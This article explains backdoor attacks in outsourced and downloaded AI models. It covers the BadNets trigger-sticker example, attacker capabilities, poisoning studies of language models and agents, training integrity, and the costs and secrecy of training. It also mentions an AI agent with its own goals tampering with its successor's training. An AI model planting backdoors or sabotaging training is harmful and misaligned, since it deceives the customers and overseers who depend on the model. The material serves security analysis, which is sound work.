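# Outsourced model training and the attacker who controls it

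## What does it mean to control a model's training?

In outsourced model training, one organisation uses an AI model that another organisation trained. The trainer may be a cloud service that runs the computation on request, a contractor, a vendor that sells finished models, or a developer that publishes models for anyone to download. The customer usually sees little of how the model was trained. Since 2017, security researchers have studied what a dishonest trainer could do. Their main worry is a model that does well in every check the customer thinks to run but has hidden behaviour that only the trainer knows how to trigger.

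For example, a company that builds driver-assistance software might want a street-sign classifier, a program that names the sign in a photograph ("stop", "speed limit 50"). The company has plenty of labelled photographs but lacks the machines to train a classifier on them, so it hires an outside trainer.

### What the trainer delivers

Such a classifier is a neural network, a very long formula full of adjustable numbers called weights, rather than a set of rules written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. Early layers pick out edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into objects. The layout of the layers is the network's architecture. Once the architecture is fixed, the weights alone determine whether the network classifies a photograph of a stop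 sign as "stop". An engineer who opens the file sees many numbers, with no labels showing which ones help recognize a stop sign.

Training is the search for good weights. Write $F_\Theta$ for the network with weights $\Theta$. Given $S$ photographs $x_i$ with correct labels $z_i$, the trainer looks for

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is far from the correct label and small when it is close. $\Theta^*$ is the set of weights with the smallest total error on the training photographs. Trainers do not find this exact minimum. Their software makes many small corrections to the weights, each lowering the loss on a batch of photographs, and stops when the results are good enough. Chance affects the result through the starting weights, the order of the photographs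 and the rounding inside the chips, so two runs by honest trainers rarely produce the same weights. The customer therefore has no single correct set of weights to compare with the delivered ones.

A network can also do well on its training photographs by memorising them, so engineers keep some labelled photographs out of training, called validation data, and measure accuracy on those. Classifying street signs is easy by this measure. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports accuracies of 98.76% on German signs and 99.63% on American ones for the ordinary classifiers used as targets in its attacks.

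In fine-tuning, an engineer further trains a network that somebody has already trained, using a smaller set of data for a particular job. For example, an engineer can fine-tune a classifier for American signs to classify Swedish signs, with a fraction of the computation used to train the original.

### The two scenarios

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes two ways a customer can end up with a malicious model, and much of the later work builds on this account.

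In outsourced training, the customer sends the trainer its training photographs and a description of the architecture, and gets weights $\Theta'$ back. The customer does not fully trust the trainer. It has kept its validation photographs at home, and it accepts the delivery only if

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{\text{valid}}) \ge a^*$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the share of validation photographs that the network labels correctly and $a^*$ is the accuracy the customer insists on. That figure might come from knowledge of the task, from a simpler model the customer trained in-house, or from the service contract. For street signs, 98% would be a reasonable demand.

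A malicious trainer returns different weights, $\Theta^{adv}$, and has two goals. One is to pass the acceptance test. The trainer has never seen the validation photographs, but this is hardly an obstacle, since it can pass the way an honest trainer would, by making the classifier good at ordinary signs. The other goal is to install a backdoor (also called a Trojan), which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. The feature of the input that switches it on is the trigger. In the example Gu and colleagues use, and which they went on to build, the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign and the classifier's answer becomes a speed limit. Let $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$ when photograph $x$ contains the trigger. Then for every such photograph the attacker wants

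$$\arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \ne \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

The left side is the label the backdoored network gives, $l(x)$ is the label the attacker picked, and the right side is the label an honestly trained network would give. The attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong label on triggered photographs.

These goals barely conflict. Suppose the customer has 5,000 validation photographs and none shows a stop sign with that sticker. The backdoor then has no effect on the score. If five of them do show one and the classifier gets all five wrong, accuracy drops by a tenth of a percentage point, so a classifier that would have scored 99% still meets the 98% requirement.

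A network built to read signs can also perform a second, hidden task. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that classifies the sign and one that detects the sticker, with a last layer that lets the second override the first. A trainer cannot deliver this design, because the customer specified the architecture and would notice the extra parts, so the trainer has to find weights that make the ordinary architecture do both tasks. Gu and colleagues therefore allow the attacker to change the training procedure in any way, such as by adding training examples with false labels, altering settings like the learning rate (the size of each correction), or writing the final weights by hand.

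In the other scenario, the customer downloads a trained sign classifier that the attacker has published in an online repository. The customer may check the model against the public validation data that comes with it, then fine-tunes it for its own country's signs. The attacker's goals are the same, but they now apply to the fine-tuned model, which must score well on the customer's new task and still misclassify signs when the trigger appears. This is harder for the attacker because the customer runs the last stage of training, and the attack has to survive it.

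Both scenarios now apply beyond the small image classifiers of 2017. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) applies the download scenario to AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. In this case, a provider releases weights that tie a trigger to a malicious action, and a developer fine-tunes them on clean data. The two scenarios can also occur together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, different developers sometimes carry out different stages of a general-purpose model's development, and some rent the computing power for the first and largest stage. A company today might download open weights (weights that anyone can copy) and then pay a cloud provider to fine-tune them, which would make it dependent on two trainers it can't watch.

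### How much the attacker controls

Many studies of backdoors assume a weaker attacker who can only insert bad examples into the training data. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie et al., 2025) distinguishes this dataset-level attacker from the training-level attacker, who controls the training process itself.

| | Dataset-level attacker | Training-level attacker |
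|---|---|---|
| Training examples and labels | Can change some of them | Can change all of them, without telling the customer |
| Order of the examples | Cannot normally change it | Can change it |
| Training code and loss | Cannot change them | Can change them |
| Settings, such as the learning rate | Cannot change them | Can change them |
| Final weights | Can influence them only through the data | Can set them directly |
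| Architecture | Cannot change it | Can choose it for a published model, but not where the customer specified it |
| Customer's private validation data | Cannot change it | Cannot change it |

The row about order matters because an attacker can in principle create a backdoor just by reordering clean examples, as Jia and colleagues point out. In the terms used by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the dataset-level attacker has "training data control" over only a subset of the data. The training-level attacker also controls the model's parameters and source code. NIST mentions source-code control particularly for cases where the customer outsources training to a more powerful party. *SoK* (2025), a survey of backdoor defences, treats access as a spectrum, from attackers who hold the model, the algorithm and all the data to those with only indirect influence.

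The weaker attacker is already dangerous. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents into the training text. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase when the text included 250 poisoned documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

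*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls up to 0.1% of the training text but doesn't know the architecture, the settings or any later stage of training. The researchers then used clean data to train the models into agents that type commands on a computer. They measured the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. It reached 92.7% for the largest model, with 4 billion weights, when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. An input counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. A rarer trigger, an odd string of characters planted in text the agent reads, reached only 10.5%. The file path is also more worrying because it can already exist on the victim's machine. NIST describes backdoors as attacks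 that need control over the inputs at the time of use as well as over the training data, but this trigger removes the need to control the inputs.

An attacker who controls training can be sure that the poisoned data is used. Outsiders who post poisoned text online cannot be sure that it will get past the developer's filters or enter the training run at all, an approach that Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call "spray and pray". The attacker's larger advantage is that the defender can no longer rely on an honest trainer. An honest trainer can protect against poisoned data by screening the examples, looking for outliers or using a training method with built-in guarantees, but when the trainer is the attacker, all of these defences depend on the attacker to carry them out. Jia and colleagues remark that few published defences deal with this case, even though outsourced training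 was one of the first settings in which researchers described backdoors.

The research has a gap here too. Gu and colleagues give their attacker every power in the right-hand column but mostly use one, poisoned examples. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a customer who hands clean data to a malicious third party, but assumes the training process is otherwise standard. Such experiments give a lower bound on what a trainer could do.

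### Who can be in that position

The obvious parties with training-level access have it by agreement. A contractor runs the whole training job. A cloud host that offers training as a service controls the machines, the software and the customer's uploaded data. A vendor of finished models trains them before the customer arrives, and one dishonest decision during that training affects everyone who buys the model.

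A less obvious case is a republisher, who takes a model that somebody else released, alters the weights and uploads the result, perhaps under a name one letter away from the original. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, mentions a demonstration of this called PoisonGPT. The republisher had no part in the original training, but that makes no difference to anyone who downloads the altered copy, because the republisher made the final changes to its weights.

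The remaining two attackers, insiders and intruders, act inside a trainer that may be honest. Insiders already have access. Banerjee and Aarne worry about junior engineers who work directly on training, and about executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need. Intruders have to break in, which is sometimes easy. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security firm Wiz got into customers' private AI files on a platform run by the software company SAP, and into private models on Hugging Face, a large model repository. Banerjee and Aarne also consider an AI agent with goals of its own that tampers with the training of its successor. Developers already use AI models to write code, so such an agent would have opportunities to do this.

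Someone who can control a model's training may never abuse that control. Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that tests of models from public repositories had found no coordinated backdoor attack on a widely deployed system. But the list includes more than the trainer's management, so a customer with good reason to trust management still has only part of the grounds needed to trust the training.

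### Training integrity and accuracy

Training integrity means that the delivered weights came only from the agreed data, code and settings. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely for outsourced fine-tuning. The customer publishes a task that fixes the starting weights, the data, the training policy, the number of steps and anything else needed to repeat the run. An honest run is any run that follows this task on supported hardware. The definition has to allow for many honest runs, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) applies the requirement to each update. The new weights must be what the declared procedure yields from the previous weights and the declared batch of data, so even one undeclared update is a breach.

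Banerjee and Aarne define integrity more broadly, as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. This definition fits an intruder at an AI company better than a malicious vendor, because a vendor needs nobody's authorisation to train its own model as it likes. For vendors, the agreement between customer and trainer is a better standard. Even that standard is hard to apply to downloaded models, because if the publisher never declared its data and code, there is nothing to judge the weights against.

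Accuracy describes how the finished model performs, on average, on inputs like those in the validation set, whereas integrity concerns how the model was trained. An honest training run on blurry photographs has integrity but produces a poor classifier. A trainer who skips some of the batches to save money breaches integrity, though the model may still pass the acceptance test. A trainer who obtains the validation photographs and trains on them also breaches integrity, and doing so raises the measured accuracy. Liu and Sharma want to detect the same trick in published research, where researchers can train on the test questions.

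The difference matters most for backdoors. Su and colleagues tried an attack that changed a model's answers on chosen targets but barely changed its overall benchmark scores. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after the first stage of training, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. A visible fault doesn't prove tampering either, since Reese and colleagues found that a network that keeps misreading one category may contain a Trojan or may just be badly trained.

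Integrity covers only what the trainer did. Suppose an outsider had added a few hundred photographs of stickered stop signs, labelled as speed limit signs, to the company's data before the company sent it off. An honest trainer who followed the order exactly would still build in the backdoor.

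## Why do companies let others train their models?

Companies let others train their models mainly because training is expensive and copying a trained model costs almost nothing. In 2017, image classifiers already took weeks to train on many GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training), and few businesses owned that many. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sold ways to do the work in their data centres. As a sign of demand, Gu and colleagues noted that the price of an Amazon machine with 16 GPUs hit its ceiling of $144 an hour two days before the deadline for NIPS, the largest machine-learning conference. At that price, two weeks on one machine would have cost about $48,000. A cheaper option was to download a trained network and fine-tune it, which took a few hours on a single GPU.

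### What training costs now

The most capable models now cost far more to train than almost any customer could pay. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the cost of the most expensive training run over time, using estimates up to July 2026. That cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

That figure covers only the final run, the one that produces the released weights. Before that run, developers also pay for trial runs, failed ideas, and models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about $500 million of it on final runs. When they went public, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their own spending of $141 million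 and $216 million over a year. Final runs took roughly 23% of MiniMax's total and 12% of Z.ai's.

Spending has kept climbing since. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports. Its total computing bill, which also covers running the models for customers, was $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

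Training a mid-sized model costs millions of dollars. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented language model with 32 billion weights, which its developers trained on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 56 days. That is 1.376 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or $2.75 million at $2 each. This figure leaves out a lot, including about 4.9 million GPU-hours that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports the developers used, on a slower type of chip, to generate artificial training data for the Olmo 3 series. At the bottom of the range, *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a language model of about 2 billion weights trained on a budget of $5,090.

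Fine-tuning can cost less than $50. *MoE²-LoRA* (2026) uses a common shortcut that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The researchers added 39 million weights to a model with 30 billion and trained them in at most three hours on eight GPUs. That is at most 24 GPU-hours, or $48 at the same $2 rate. The comparison with Olmo 3 is a little unfair because this model uses only about a tenth of its weights at a time, which makes it cheap to train for its size.

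Heavier adaptation costs more, but still far less than training from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists two models with 70 billion weights each. Training Apertus from scratch took about 6 million GPU-hours. Adapting a downloaded Llama model into SEA-LION, with further training that included Southeast Asian languages, took about 76,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, Apertus would cost $12 million and the SEA-LION adaptation about $150,000.

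### Spreading the cost

Training is a fixed cost. The trainer pays it once, whether one customer uses the model or a million do. If training costs $F$, serving one customer costs $v$, and there are $n$ customers, the average cost per customer is

$$c(n) = \frac{F}{n} + v$$

Only the training cost per customer falls as more customers join, but training a frontier model is enormously expensive. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. If those customers alone covered the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training in 2025, each would pay about $340,000. None of them could train a comparable model for that. A new competitor with 100 customers would have to recover $41 million from each to cover the same spending.

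*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) concludes that such costs lead to a small number of institutions training networks for everybody else. This is convincing at the frontier but much less so for a $5,090 model, which a university group can afford to train. Denain and Wu point out that most of the money goes on finding out what works, so a company that learns this from others could avoid much of the expense. MiniMax's spending fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, so they call the evidence inconclusive. If a company that follows others does spend less, the market can support a handful of rival trainers instead of one or two, but most customers would still rely on someone else to train their models.

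### A worked example

Suppose a travel company wants a model with about 30 billion weights to answer customers' questions in its own style. It could train one from scratch, pay a managed service to fine-tune an existing model, or download a model and fine-tune it in-house.

Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2 and an engineer costs $4,000 a week. To train a model from scratch, the company needs a training run like Olmo 3's and, say, ten engineers for half a year. Fine-tuning takes 24 GPU-hours per attempt, and the company makes 20 attempts before it is satisfied. Doing this in-house takes one engineer four weeks. The managed service charges five times the raw cost of computing but needs only one week of the engineer's time. The staffing figures and the fivefold markup are invented for this example.

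| | Computing | Engineers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | $2,750,000 | $1,040,000 | $3,790,000 |
| Managed fine-tuning | $4,800 | $4,000 | $8,800 |
| Download and fine-tune in-house | $960 | $16,000 | $16,960 |

The managed service is cheaper here despite its markup, because the engineer's time costs more than the chips. That would hold until the markup passed 13.5 times. The total for training from scratch is too low, since it assumes the first full-sized run succeeds. If final runs made up the same share of this company's computing as they did at OpenAI or MiniMax, the computing alone would cost $12 million to $29 million.

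Both cheap options start from weights that somebody else trained. Training from scratch purely to avoid a hidden backdoor would cost a company about $3.77 million extra. If the company estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance that the downloaded model had a backdoor, the expense would make sense only if the backdoor could do more than $3.77 billion of damage to the company. Few travel companies could lose that much, but a bank or a defence ministry might decide the expense is justified.

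### Reasons besides the price

Some companies can afford to train a model but lack the expertise to do it well. In a 2024 study of frontier models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs, so a newcomer needs skilled researchers as well as a rented data centre. A lack of experience doesn't always stop a company, though. Arcee AI, an American company of about 30 people, trained Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights, although it had never trained anything on that scale, according to an announcement quoted by Interconnects. VentureBeat reported that the company committed $20 million to the effort, nearly half of all the money it had raised. A firm whose main business is something else would rarely take that risk.

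A company that downloads a trained model also benefits from data it could never have gathered itself. A travel company may have millions of support conversations, which are ideal for fine-tuning, but a language model first has to learn language, and Arcee used 17 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) for that. Some of the best text is now for sale only to large buyers. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports licensing deals worth about $400 million for the publisher News Corp and about $60 million a year for the discussion site Reddit.

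Fine-tuning an existing model is also faster than training one from scratch. Olmo 3's main run took eight weeks, and its developers then spent another three weeks on extra training for an improved version. Arcee needed six months. A fine-tuning run can finish in a few hours, and if a better base model appears next month, the company can fine-tune that one too.

Access to chips is another reason to outsource. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has committed $417 billion to future capacity, and must make many of those payments whether or not it uses the machines. Smaller buyers compete for what remains. Even the big trainers don't own all the computers they use. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and MiniMax does all its research and development on cloud services. A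 customer who buys from a specialist may therefore also depend on the specialist's suppliers, usually without knowing who they are.

### How much the customer gives up

A company that rents machines and runs its own code on them gives up the least control. It chooses the data, writes the training program, sets the learning rate, and can save the weights at every stage to inspect later. It can't see the physical chips or the host's own software underneath. The examples of Anthropic and MiniMax suggest that this arrangement is very common among companies that train large models. Arcee AI wanted to stop depending on other companies' models, but its *Trinity-Large-Preview* still lists an outside computing partner and an outside data partner.

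With a managed service, the customer also lets the provider run the training program. In an early version that Google offered in 2017, users uploaded a model description and training data, and Google's machines did the training. More recently, the American start-up Thinking Machines released a tool for customising open models, and eight of the models it supported at launch were from Alibaba's Qwen family (The Wire China, 2025). The customer typically sees the data it uploaded, the settings it picked from a menu, and a chart of the loss during training. Some services then give the customer the weights. Others, particularly those that fine-tune closed models, give it only black-box access, which means it can send the model questions but can't read its weights.

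A contractor takes over the decisions as well. The customer describes the job and perhaps supplies data, and the contractor picks the starting model, adds its own data and decides how to train. This was Arcee's whole business before Trinity. Data Phoenix lists SK Telecom, a South Korean telecoms company, among the customers for whom Arcee customised models. The contract determines what the customer sees. At a minimum, the customer gets a working model and can run an acceptance test, but it may learn about the training only from the contractor's own account. These projects are also the hardest to count, because outsiders may see only a product with the customer's name on it.

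The last form is a finished model, which the customer has no part in training. A customer that pays for a closed model through an online service sees only the model's answers. One that downloads an open-weight model gets white-box access, meaning it can read and change every weight, so it can examine the model more closely than clients of some managed services can. However, the publisher usually keeps the training data and much of the code secret.

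Finished models are by far the most common purchase. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that tracks its business customers' spending. In July 2026, Anthropic had a 43.5% share and OpenAI 39.7%. Only 6.1% of the businesses that spent money on AI paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp counts only payments, so it misses models that companies download for free and run on their own servers. The real share of open models must be higher, by an amount that can't be calculated from spending data.

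Nolan's newsletter lists reports that Nvidia agreed to buy the model repository Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, another sign that downloading models has become big business. Established companies also build products on models from the repository. Thomson Reuters adapted a Qwen model to review documents, a task it previously gave to Anthropic's Claude. The legal software company Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Both companies control the last stage of training but inherit the results of all the earlier stages.

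### The House chairmen's investigation

The most detailed account of why American companies choose Chinese open-weight models comes from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives. They published their findings on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives three reasons: the models are cheap, companies can customise them, and they perform competitively with leading American systems. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, notes that these reasons apply to both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies.

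The chairmen examined three companies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

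Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, is the most relevant case for customers who want assurance about a model. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the base model. Until then, programmers who used Composer 2 had no way of knowing that two companies had trained it, or that Moonshot was the first.

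Price explains much of the appeal. Fortune (2026) compared the cost of a million tokens of output, roughly 750,000 words: $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more of its employees to Kimi and GLM models. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026), published when the investigation began, reported that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap".

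The chairmen also found that American companies had few comparable American models to choose from. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year, and that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest ranking that the committees reviewed. American developers are trying to catch up. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes new open models from Thinking Machines and Nvidia that are meant for customers to adapt.

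The low prices may not last. The chairmen attribute them partly to state support and heavy losses, and they accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy capabilities from American models. Some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Changes in price or licensing would matter more to a company that cannot easily replace its models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

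These findings need some care because the chairmen wanted to make a case for new policies, such as keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work. They also describe their three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive", and three companies can't show how common the practice is. But the companies supplied the details of their own use, and the reasons for adoption match what executives had already said in public.

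As a precaution, the companies run Chinese models on American servers. This greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will reach China, as the committees acknowledge, but it does nothing about hidden behaviour in the weights, which are the same wherever the model runs.

### Could a specialist be the safer choice?

A company that trains its own model can still be attacked. Its employees could tamper with a training run, and it still collects text from the internet, where Souly and colleagues showed that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Defending against this takes people who can screen data, restrict access to the training machines and record who changed what. Those are largely fixed costs too. A trainer with thousands of customers can afford a full-time security team, while the travel company in the example might have one engineer doing all of it part-time.

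Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper that companies running open-weight models on their own machines may have to supply safety and security controls that a provider would otherwise handle, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Closed models frequently come with guardrails and monitoring, whereas open ones often come as files alone. Microsoft sells hosted AI services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the warning is about running models, not training them. It still fairly describes what a small customer takes on.

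The argument for using specialists is strongest when the threat is outsiders or careless mistakes. It is weaker when intruders are willing to spend heavily, because a trainer that serves thousands of companies is a far more valuable target than any one of them. It fails when the trainer is dishonest, because the security team then works for the attacker. A large trainer could lose most of its customers if it were proven to have planted a backdoor, but that deters only a trainer who expects someone to find it.

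## Why do sellers keep the training process secret?

The risk of getting caught would deter a dishonest trainer more if customers could see how it trained its models. But sellers usually keep the training data, code and records of the run to themselves. Companies sell most software in a similar way, as a file that computers can run but people can't easily read.

A seller that disclosed its choice of data, methods and settings would help its competitors. They could skip much of the trial and error that takes up most of a developer's computing budget for research, though they would still have to pay for a final training run of their own. A competitor that obtained the model's weights could skip that run too, because copying the file would give it the finished model.

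*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they tell the public. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Some of the drop may come from the indicators and companies added to the index in 2025, but some developers did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but didn't in 2025. The index doesn't count anything a vendor tells paying customers in private.

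### Trade secrets

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, has made a detailed commercial case for secrecy. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing it. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets. American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and the owner has tried to keep it secret.

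The motion uses legal data as an example. Many developers collect court rulings from the courts' own websites. A developer that also uses less obvious sources might build a model that answers legal questions better, but if it had to name those sources, its rivals could collect the same material. Rivals would also learn from a dataset's size how much data they lack, and from the cleaning methods which data xAI considers most useful.

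Trade secrecy is a convincing reason to withhold a detailed list of sources, but a less convincing reason to withhold a summary. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI hadn't shown that its own differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries.

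But those summaries are very broad. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) describes OpenAI's summary, which covers all the company's systems together and lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Rivals and customers worried about tampering learn almost nothing from this. The other companies' compliance shows only that publishing a vague summary is harmless. An appeals court heard xAI's case on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled ten days later.

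xAI also argues that consumers care far more about how a model performs than about the data behind it. That may be true of most people choosing a chatbot. But a backdoored model performs well on ordinary inputs, so performance is poor evidence of honest training. A group of AI researchers made a more general version of this point to the appeal court. They argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

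Employees who leave can also take training recipes with them. xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information from former xAI staff. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed the suit because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used any. If suits over suspected leaks are this hard to win, companies have more reason to limit what anyone knows.

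### Licensed and contested data

Some secrecy protects the seller from lawsuits and bad publicity. The clearest evidence is *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case that a group of authors brought over the books Meta used to train its Llama models. Meta tried to license books from publishers but gave up when this proved harder than expected. It then trained on copies from "shadow libraries", websites that offer free books whether or not they are under copyright, according to the US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

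During the case, Meta asked to black out large parts of the two sides' arguments. Judge Vince Chhabria called this "preposterous" in *Order re Meta's Sealing Requests* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He found that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to protect information that competitors could use. In one document that Meta wanted to hide, an employee warned that media coverage of a dataset the company knew to be pirated "may undermine our negotiating position with regulators". The ruling covers one set of court papers, so it doesn't prove that Meta keeps other secrets for the same reason. But developers do have a financial reason to worry about what their data contains. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a similar case.

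A license to train on a newspaper's archive rarely includes permission to republish it. A developer with such a license usually can't release its full dataset even if it wants to, but it could still name the newspaper.

A customer can't tell why a seller refuses to show its training data. The seller may be hiding pirated books, a clever data source, or a few hundred poisoned examples. Because honest sellers also refuse, a refusal raises no suspicion.

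### Personal data

Training data can include names, addresses, private messages and medical details. A company that trained a support model on its customers' conversations could not publish those conversations without exposing the people who wrote them. Privacy is probably the best reason to withhold the data itself.

Privacy is a poor reason to withhold a description of the training data, because a developer can reveal that the data includes personal information, and roughly how much, without exposing anyone. Yet companies have scored badly on disclosing this, as well as on copyright and licences, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Since the secrecy goes well beyond what privacy requires, privacy is unlikely to be the main motive. Some cryptographic proofs could in principle let a trainer demonstrate facts about its data without showing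 the data, which would further weaken the privacy argument.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without seeing the recipe, by training another model on its output. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a later report by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, makes similar accusations against six companies and concludes that they saved significant time and money this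 way.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains why the company hides the exact text of the intermediate steps its models work through before they answer. That text can contain information that the answer leaves out, which makes it especially useful for training a copy. In the company's own tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54% of attempts on average. With the updated safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, they succeeded in 0.2%. OpenAI also cites safety, because a copy may have the original's skill at hacking or biology without its safeguards.

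Distillation gives sellers a reason to hide a model's reasoning and watch for suspicious accounts. It is a weaker reason to keep training data secret, because the copier needs only the model's output. If anything, distillation makes the training recipe a little less valuable, since a rival can get some of the benefit without it. Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers, who lose a record that might help them work out why a model did something strange.

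### Customers have secrets too

A bank that wants a fraud-detection model has excellent training data in its own records. To have a contractor train the model, the bank would have to send out those records and trust the contractor not to leak them or use them to improve a rival bank's model. Some data owners restrict access even within the company. xAI, for example, gives employees access only to the datasets they need, and only for as long as a project requires. A bank with similar rules would hesitate to give an outsider all of its records.

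A bank that wants to protect its records as intellectual property and lacks the staff to train a model can buy a finished fraud detector. The records then stay in the building, but the bank gives up control of training, because the vendor has already chosen the architecture, the data and the training method. The bank can test the detector on its own records and, if it gets the weights, fine-tune it in-house, but it can't undo the vendor's earlier choices.

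Airbnb's use of Qwen models has a similar effect. Its guests' conversations don't have to go to Alibaba, but Alibaba controlled the original training. Reese and colleagues observe that organisations like these often know little or nothing about how their models were made. For that reason, the American research programme on Trojans concentrated on inspecting models after training.

### The sealed block and the golden chip

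For decades, companies that design chips have usually bought some of the parts, such as a processor or a memory controller, as sealed, ready-made blocks called IP (intellectual property) cores. The vendor may deliver a core as a description that the buyer's software turns into circuits, or as a fixed layout. Either way, the buyer connects it to the rest of the chip and relies on the vendor for what is inside.

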